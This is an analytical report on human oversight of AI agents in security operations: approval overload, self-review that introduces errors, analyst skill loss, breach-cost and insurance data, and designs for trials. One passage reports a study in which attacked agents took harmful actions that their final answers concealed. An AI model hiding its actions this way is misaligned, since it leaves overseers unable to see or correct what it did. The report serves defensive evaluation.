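A safeguard can increase risk if people rely on it for more than it delivers. CrowdStrike trusted its faulty validator, and a company could trust an AI agent in the same way after a successful pilot. Suppose the agent catches all 59 attacks in a trial. Its miss rate could still be as high as 5%, the upper bound at 95% confidence. Analysts who review the alerts it closes may catch some of the attacks it misses. If the company ends that review because of the perfect score, and the agent handles 1,000 attacks a year, a 5% miss rate would let about 50 go unnoticed each year.

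Approval can also become a formality. An approver who receives 400 requests in an eight-hour shift has at most 72 seconds for each, whereas analysts using AI in Microsoft's phishing trial took 2.8 minutes over a malicious email. The company would have a record of a person approving every action, but that person could not have examined most of them at the trial's pace. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) predicts that people who rely too heavily on an AI's judgement may approve destructive operations.

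The approver may also see too little to object. In most of the scenarios Dziemian and colleagues designed, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out a harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. The 8,648 successful attacks therefore include many in which a user who read only that answer would have seen nothing wrong. Most agents keep a record of the tools they used, but the researchers consider these records too long and complex for people to check effectively. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) warns that an analyst may also believe false evidence planted by an attacker because it arrives in a report from a system that is usually right.

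Asking an AI system to check its own work can make it less accurate. Tsegai and colleagues tested one agent design that reviewed and revised its own verdicts. The review corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct verdicts into errors. In a second design, which wrote and answered its own checking questions, the check corrected 25 errors and introduced 132. A buyer who read only that each agent "verifies its conclusions" would have thought the check was an advantage. In the researchers' own system, a separate judging agent corrected 31 wrong verdicts and reversed no correct ones. This is some evidence for independent review, though the system was tested on the same alerts that shaped its design.

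Many SOCs may not have decided who should check what. *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), the security vendor Elastic's page about a survey by the training organisation SANS, reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

The main remedy is to base each extension of autonomy on evidence about that action. The approver should see the original evidence and a short list of proposed changes, both produced by ordinary software rather than the agent. Managers can count the requests each approver receives and plant errors, as Microsoft's trial did, to check whether the review is weak. Nobody appears to have measured whether SOCs that run such checks then grant autonomy more wisely.

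### Loss of skill through disuse

All of these remedies need analysts who can investigate without the AI when it is down, when an attacker has manipulated it or when its verdict looks wrong. Analysts who rarely investigate by hand may gradually lose that ability. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* also warns that if AI takes over routine work such as log analysis, beginners will lose the tasks they would have learned from. Both effects are still predictions for working SOCs.

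The closest evidence from security is about learners. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined six years of data from online security competitions run by Carnegie Mellon University. It reports a 43-point gap in improvement rates between participants from before and after the spread of AI tools. In 2026, the median time to a participant's first solution of a hard challenge was five minutes. Kearns and colleagues conclude that people can now get the right answer without building the skill. That is plausible, but the groups may differ in other ways, and participants who use AI to score highly from the start have less room to improve. The data also come from people who may never have acquired the skill, not from analysts who had it and lost it.

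The best-known measurement of skill loss among experienced professionals comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

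*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out objections to treating the colonoscopy study as evidence that doctors lost skill. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how often doctors find adenomas, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument. The number of adenomas per examination and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of skill. The study also had no control group, so seasonal changes could explain part of the result. The study gives SOCs a reason to watch for loss of skill among analysts, but it does not estimate how much they will lose.

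A SOC could have analysts work some cases without the AI every week and hold occasional exercises with it switched off. If the cases have known answers, the SOC can also track how accurate analysts are without the AI. But small teams would struggle to detect a gradual decline. Suppose ten analysts each judge 20 known attacks before the AI arrives and another 20 a year later. If their true detection rate has fallen from 80% to 74%, the comparison has only about a 30% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. Several SOCs could pool their results to detect such a decline more reliably. Regular manual practice is a sensible precaution, but no published study appears to show how much analysts need to keep their skills.

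## Evidence on incidents and losses

Nobody appears to have measured whether readiness checks, pilots or human oversight reduce the number or cost of incidents when a security team adopts AI. The nearest evidence comes from companies' accounts of their own projects, IBM's annual study of data breaches, and insurance claims.

### The Forum's 20 case studies

The World Economic Forum illustrates its advice with 20 case studies that partner organisations submitted. The table sorts them by main reported result.

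| Main result | Case studies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Time, effort or productivity, with a figure | 11 | Accenture cut the security review of a website from about 15 minutes to under one |
| Accuracy or detection, with a figure | 4 | Santander improved its detection of phishing by at least 10% |
| Number of flaws repaired | 1 | A Google agent repaired more than 100 critical security flaws |
| Improvement without a figure | 4 | Allianz responds to alerts faster |

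No case study gives the number of incidents before and after the company started using the AI, uses a comparison group or describes a project that failed. The case studies also contain little about the practices the Forum recommends. Only PETRONAS mentions a pilot, and only PETRONAS and Standard Chartered describe a gradual rollout. Several companies have people review the AI's work. At Google, for example, researchers check every repair the agent writes before submitting it. But none of these companies reports how many mistakes the reviewers caught.

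In two case studies, organisations claim to have reduced harm but give no figures for the reduction. The Dubai Electronic Security Center built a browser extension that blocks malicious websites, and says that it makes phishing succeed less often. Its only measurement is the extension's accuracy in identifying malicious sites, which is above 95%. To show that phishing succeeds less often, it would have to compare how many people lose passwords or money with and without the extension. The company Cybervergent says that its AI monitoring has helped to almost eliminate theft of source code and other confidential information. If it uses the same monitoring to count thefts, the count will leave out any theft that the monitoring misses.

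Organisations are also more likely to submit successes than failures, including successes due to luck, so the case studies are better evidence of what organisations use AI for than of how much it helps.

The white paper's only figure for losses comes from the 2025 edition of IBM's study. According to the Forum, organisations that used AI extensively in security shortened breaches by about 80 days and reduced their average cost by $1.9 million. The 2026 edition has similar results.

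### What IBM compared

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* covers 602 organisations that suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study, and IBM, which sells security AI, sponsored it and analysed the results. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Use of AI and automation in security | Average cost of a breach | Average time to identify and contain it |
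|---|---|---|
| Extensive (36% of organisations) | $4.00 million | 215 days |
| None | $5.93 million | 280 days |
| All organisations in the study | $4.99 million | 247 days |

Extensive users therefore had breaches that cost $1.93 million less than those of non-users and ended 65 days sooner. IBM (2026) reports that one in four organisations were non-users, which implies that breaches at the remaining organisations, those with limited use, cost about $5.3 million on average. Costs fall as use increases, which could be because the tools helped or because heavy users had cheaper breaches for some other reason.

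Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the study cannot show how often breaches occur with or without AI. A lower average cost per breach also does not necessarily mean lower total losses. For example, 1,000 companies without AI might suffer 80 small breaches a year at $1 million each and 20 large ones at $10 million each. The table shows two ways AI might change these figures.

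| | Breaches | Average cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | $2.8 million | $280 million |
| AI prevents half the small breaches | 60 | $4.0 million | $240 million |
| AI prevents nothing, but reveals 100 minor breaches that nobody would have noticed, at $0.1 million each | 200 | $1.45 million | $290 million |

If AI prevents small breaches, the companies save $40 million, but the average cost per breach rises, which makes AI look harmful. If AI reveals small breaches but doesn't prevent them, the average cost per breach falls by almost half, which makes AI look helpful even though total losses rise slightly.

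Better-run companies may be both more likely to adopt AI and quicker to recover from a breach. A company with a large security budget can afford AI as well as good backups, experienced staff and a rehearsed plan. Suppose a breach costs $3.5 million at a well-run company and $6.5 million at a badly run one, and AI makes no difference to either. If 80% of extensive AI users are well run but only 20% of non-users are, the average costs will be $4.1 million and $5.9 million, which is almost the gap IBM found. As Emerging Europe points out, IBM's study does not adjust for the maturity of each organisation's security programme.

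The individual costs are also uncertain. For IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), researchers interviewed staff about the costs and extrapolated some of them instead of using actual cost data. IBM warns against calculating margins of error because the researchers did not choose organisations at random, and it believes the sample leans towards those with mature security or privacy programmes. The 2026 edition has the same limitations. The similar gap in the 2025 edition therefore adds little evidence, since the same bias could produce the same result each year.

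The 2025 edition also left out breaches of more than 113,620 records, though such large breaches can account for much of the total loss. Pain and Romanosky (2026), researchers at the Geneva Association (an insurance research body) and RAND, cite an estimate that the median loss from a breach is now nearly $3 million, while the costliest tenth of loss events in 2024 averaged more than $28 million.

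IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) nevertheless presents the $1.93 million as a saving that AI and automation deliver. AI and automation may well cause some of the difference. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65 million, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones, and AI could save money by finding intruders sooner. But complicated breaches probably last longer and cost more, so even this comparison does not show how much a company would save by ending the same breach earlier.

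### IBM's findings on AI governance

IBM also asked how the organisations govern AI in general, including the chatbots and other tools employees use. Emerging Europe reports that 68% had no finished AI governance policy, 38% had a strict approval process for deploying AI and 29% regularly checked for unapproved AI tools. This approval is permission to introduce an AI system, and does not require a person to agree before a security agent locks an account.

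Among organisations that had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, 92% lacked proper access controls, which limit who can use an AI system and what data it can reach. This figure alone is weak evidence about the effect of such controls, because only 40% of all organisations in the study applied them to their AI models and data.

About 21% of the 602 organisations, or 126, had an AI-related breach, and about ten of these had proper access controls. About 241 organisations in the whole study had access controls. If "access controls" meant the same thing in both questions, 4% of organisations with them had an AI-related breach, compared with 32% of those without.

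This large difference supports restricting access to AI, and access controls could plausibly prevent such breaches. However, the organisations described their controls after the breach, and people whose AI system has just been attacked are more likely to call its controls inadequate. The study also leaves out companies whose controls helped them avoid breaches altogether. Well-run companies may again have both better controls and, for other reasons, fewer AI-related breaches. The study did not test pilots, staged rollouts or human review of a SOC's AI.

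### Security questionnaires and insurance claims

Unlike IBM's sample, insurance data include companies that suffered no breach, so they allow comparisons that IBM's sample does not. Marsh McLennan, a large insurance broker and consultancy, has used its clients' data to compare companies that have a security control with companies that lack it. Its *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023) describes the method.

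The broker took clients' answers to a questionnaire with hundreds of questions about their security and turned them into "yes" or "no". It then matched them with a year of US claims, from November 2020 to November 2021, including reports of events that had caused no insured loss. For each control it calculated

signal strength = (share of "no" companies with a claim) / (share of "yes" companies with a claim).

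Signal strength is the claim rate among companies without a control divided by the rate among companies with it. Running or hiring a security operations centre with set alert thresholds and automatic monitoring had a signal strength of 2.19, so companies without one were about twice as likely to have a claim.

The highest score was 5.58, for tools that automatically enforce secure settings on a company's computers. But 96% of companies had such tools, so the score depends on the few that did not. In a sample of 1,000 companies, only 40 would lack them. If 2% of the companies with the tools had a claim, about four or five of the 40 without them would have had one, and a single claim more or less would change the score by roughly a fifth.

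Some of the results look implausible as effects of the controls. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, as well as a password. Companies that required it for administrators scored 0.85, and those that required it for their most sensitive data scored 0.84, meaning that both groups had nearly a fifth more claims than companies that did not. Marsh McLennan suggests that the measure has to be widespread to work, and companies that used it in three different areas did have fewer claims. Companies may also adopt it because attackers target them more often. Favourable scores call for the same caution about cause and effect. The broker considered each control separately, without adjusting for the others a company had.

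The broker repeated the analysis in 2025 with data from thousands of organisations. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. These rehearsals include tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through what each of them would do in an imagined attack. If 100 of every 1,000 companies that did not rehearse suffered such an event, about 87 of every 1,000 that rehearsed would suffer one.

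Companies that rehearse their response to a breach are, slightly surprisingly, less likely to have one. Marsh McLennan's explanation is that rehearsals encourage companies to improve the rest of their security. That is plausible, but companies that can spare staff for an exercise probably also have more money and better security to begin with. The broker sells insurance and advice on cyber risk, so it benefits when clients take up these controls. Its researchers were still careful in their wording, and Insurance Portal quotes them as writing that basic security practices "correlated highly with a reduction in the likelihood of cyber incidents".

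The 13% figure concerns general preparedness and does not directly relate to AI. The Forum similarly advises rehearsing AI failures, but a ransomware exercise does not show whether a SOC could cope if its AI agent stopped working.

Another of the broker's results bears more directly on human approval. Endpoint detection and response software watches laptops and servers for attacks, and can either raise an alert or, in blocking mode, stop suspicious activity by itself. According to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025), companies that used blocking mode were less likely to suffer a breach. This gives some support for letting software take simple actions without waiting for a person. But a count of breaches measures only the benefit of acting quickly, and leaves out the legitimate programs that the software blocked by mistake.

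Help Net Security also reports that companies got more value from a SIEM when they kept adjusting its detection rules. That fits the advice to monitor AI after deployment, although someone who adjusts a rule because it raises too many alerts may learn nothing about the attacks it misses.

Comparing organisations that use a control with those that don't becomes harder as the control spreads. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that 91% of organisations now have endpoint detection and response, up from 82% in 2023. The remaining 9% may be unusual in many ways. The same problem already affects AI, since most organisations in the Forum's survey use it in security. Comparing how organisations use AI would probably be more informative than comparing users with non-users.

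### What recent claims figures leave open

Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) says that the frequency of cyber incidents stabilised in several markets in 2025, and credits AI-driven detection and improved resilience, citing "recent reports". A market-wide trend cannot establish that these were the causes, because attackers may have changed their methods in the same year, or insurers may have changed their terms and customers.

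Chubb's own claims also show why counting incidents is not enough. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that claims from large companies fell from about 15 per 100 policies in 2024 to roughly 10 in 2025, while the average cost of a claim nearly doubled. Two-thirds as many claims at almost twice the cost would mean that losses per policy rose by up to a third. A safety measure judged only by the number of claims could therefore appear to succeed even if their total cost rose.

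Smaller companies make claims less often. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports a 1.54% claims rate in 2025 among more than 100,000 customers of the insurer Coalition. The rate rose by 3%, but the average claim fell by 19% to $116,000. Coalition credits better security and faster response for the fall, again without a comparison group.

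No insurer, regulator or university appears to have published incident rates broken down by how organisations oversee their defensive AI, for example whether a person must approve its actions or anyone audits the alerts it closes.

### How many organisations a study needs

Incidents are rare in any one organisation, so a study has to follow many organisations to tell a real reduction from luck. Let *a* be the average number of incidents per organisation per year without a safeguard and *b* the average with it. Let *n* be the number of organisation-years in each group, where 50 companies followed for two years supply 100 organisation-years. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates, a measure of how much it varies by chance, is

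√((*a* + *b*)/*n*).

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. For this, the difference *a* − *b* has to be about 2.8 times the standard error. Squaring 2.8 gives about 7.85, and solving for *n* gives

*n* ≈ 7.85(*a* + *b*)/(*a* − *b*)².

If a safeguard cuts incidents by 25%, from 2 a year to 1.5, each group needs 7.85 × 3.5/0.25, or about 110 organisation-years. The next table applies the formula to other cases. A rate of 0.1 is roughly that of Chubb's large customers in 2025, and 0.0154 is Coalition's.

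| Incidents per organisation per year | Organisation-years per group to detect a 50% fall | To detect a 25% fall | To detect a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 110 | 750 |
| 0.1 | 470 | 2,200 | 14,900 |
| 0.0154 | 3,100 | 14,300 | 97,000 |

If about 10% of companies without rehearsals suffer a material event each year, a study would need about 8,700 organisation-years in each group to detect a 13% reduction reliably. A single company cannot collect that much data, and most vendors' case studies cannot provide it. Even Marsh McLennan's data may be too limited, and the broker's press release gives no margin of error for the 13% figure.

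Real studies need more organisations than the table shows, because some companies attract far more attacks than others and one flaw in popular software can cause incidents at hundreds of companies in the same week. Costs are harder to study than counts because a few very large losses can dominate the total. If a safeguard reduces the number of incidents without changing how their costs vary, a study of losses needs 1 + *c*² times as many organisation-years as a study of counts, where *c* is the standard deviation of the cost of an incident divided by its mean. With *c* = 3, the requirement rises from 2,200 organisation-years to 22,000.

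Safeguards on AI are even harder to test because they may prevent only a small share of all incidents. Suppose a company has two incidents a year, and mistakes by its AI agent cause 5% of them. If human approval prevents half of these mistakes, the total falls only from 2 to 1.95 a year, and researchers need about 12,400 organisation-years per group to detect the change. If they count the incidents caused by AI separately, that rate falls from 0.1 to 0.05 a year, and they need only 470 organisation-years per group. They should still count the other incidents, since waiting for approval may give attackers more time.

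A study also needs a count of incidents that does not depend on how well the AI finds attacks. If a company buys a better detector and finds intrusions it used to miss, it will record more incidents. Researchers could focus on events that a company would notice anyway, such as a ransom demand, a fraudulent payment or an outage that stops work.

### Randomising the order of rollout

The most convincing feasible study would randomise the order in which customers receive a product, since vendors already release products in stages. Suppose a security vendor has 4,400 willing customers, each with an average of 0.1 incidents a year. It gives an AI agent to a randomly chosen half in January and the same agent to the rest a year later. The first year would provide 2,200 organisation-years per group, enough to detect a 25% fall in incidents under the formula's assumptions. Random assignment would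 also prevent the self-selection that weakened Microsoft's Copilot study.

The same method could test a safeguard. All the customers would receive the agent at once, and the researchers would randomly assign them to two groups. In one group, the agent would have to wait for approval before ending a suspicious session, while in the other it could end the session and an analyst could reverse the decision. In both groups, the agent would need approval for drastic actions, such as wiping a laptop. The researchers would count successful attacks and wrongful interruptions in each group, and an independent committee could stop the trial if one arrangement proved clearly worse.

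Some customers would not follow the arrangement they were randomly assigned. The researchers should still count them in their original group, because a team that switches off approval may differ from one that keeps it. Counting them this way keeps the comparison fair, though it makes the measured effect smaller if many customers switch.

An insurer with as many customers as Coalition could reach even the 14,300 organisation-years per group needed at a claims rate of 1.54%. It could not force customers to adopt a safeguard, but it could offer a random half free help. Pain and Romanosky cite a survey in which nearly a third of respondents did not know whether their cyber policy included free risk management services, or knew of none, so an offer might well change some companies' behaviour. But if the offer led only 20% of companies to adopt a safeguard that cuts incidents by 25%, claims across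 the whole group would fall by 5%, and detecting that would take about 400,000 organisation-years per group. Such a trial could therefore show whether offers change companies' behaviour, but probably not whether they reduce claims.

### Pooling claims data

Insurers could learn something without a trial by adding a few questions to the forms companies already fill in. They could ask what the AI may do without approval, when that permission began, how the company piloted the AI, and how many closed alerts analysts audit each month. Several insurers could then pool the answers and link them to later claims. Unlike Marsh McLennan's 2023 analysis, this study should adjust for each company's size, industry, earlier claims and other security controls. It should also use difference-in-differences, as the Copilot study did.

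Some bias would remain, since companies would still choose their own safeguards. The answers may also be unreliable, because companies applying for insurance have a reason to make their security look good. Pain and Romanosky note that after an attack, companies may withhold information that could damage their reputation or expose them to legal action. Data collected automatically from security tools could confirm some answers, such as whether an agent needs approval to disable an account.

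We would learn less about small companies from pooled insurance claims. Pain and Romanosky cite estimates that only about 10% of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance, and those that buy it may be more careful than the rest.

### Simulated attacks and near misses

Trials that use simulated attacks need far fewer organisations because researchers can stage as many attacks as they like. They could place a harmless marked file on a company's network and ask testers to copy it using real attackers' methods. For each attack, the researchers would randomly decide whether the agent needs approval to contain it. They would then record whether the testers copied the file before the attack was contained, which is closer to real harm than whether the agent raised an alert.

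If testers succeed in 40% of attacks under one arrangement and 30% under the other, a study needs about 350 attacks per group to detect the difference. Forty companies could provide enough if each underwent nine attacks per group, although repeated attacks on one company would provide less information than the same number spread across different companies. The companies would also have to continue ordinary work during the attacks and record wrongful containments, since an agent that isolated every computer would stop all the testers. The results would depend on how closely the simulated attacks resembled real ones.

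Near-miss reports would provide evidence from real work. A near miss is a mistake that somebody or something catches before it causes an incident, for example when an approver refuses to let an agent isolate the payroll server. Suppose an agent requests 1,000 containments in a year and approvers refuse 100. If later investigation shows that 70 of the refused requests concerned harmless activity and 30 concerned real attacks, the refusals prevented 70 wrongful containments but delayed the response to 30 attacks. The SOC could then estimate the losses that each group of refusals prevented or caused.

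Pilots and staged rollouts could supply similar records. A company could report that it rejected an agent because of mistakes in shadow mode, or that a vendor stopped an update after it crashed machines in the first group. The company should also record which check caught the problem, how many people or machines the mistake would otherwise have affected, and how many correct actions that check delayed.

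A shared scheme would need to protect the companies that report, since few would volunteer their mistakes if customers or competitors could identify them. It would also need the total number of AI actions, pilots and updates, because 50 near misses among 1,000 actions is a much higher rate than 50 among a million. Even then, a rise in reports could mean that the AI is making more mistakes or that people are reporting more of them. Checking a random sample of the AI's actions would help investigators tell which.
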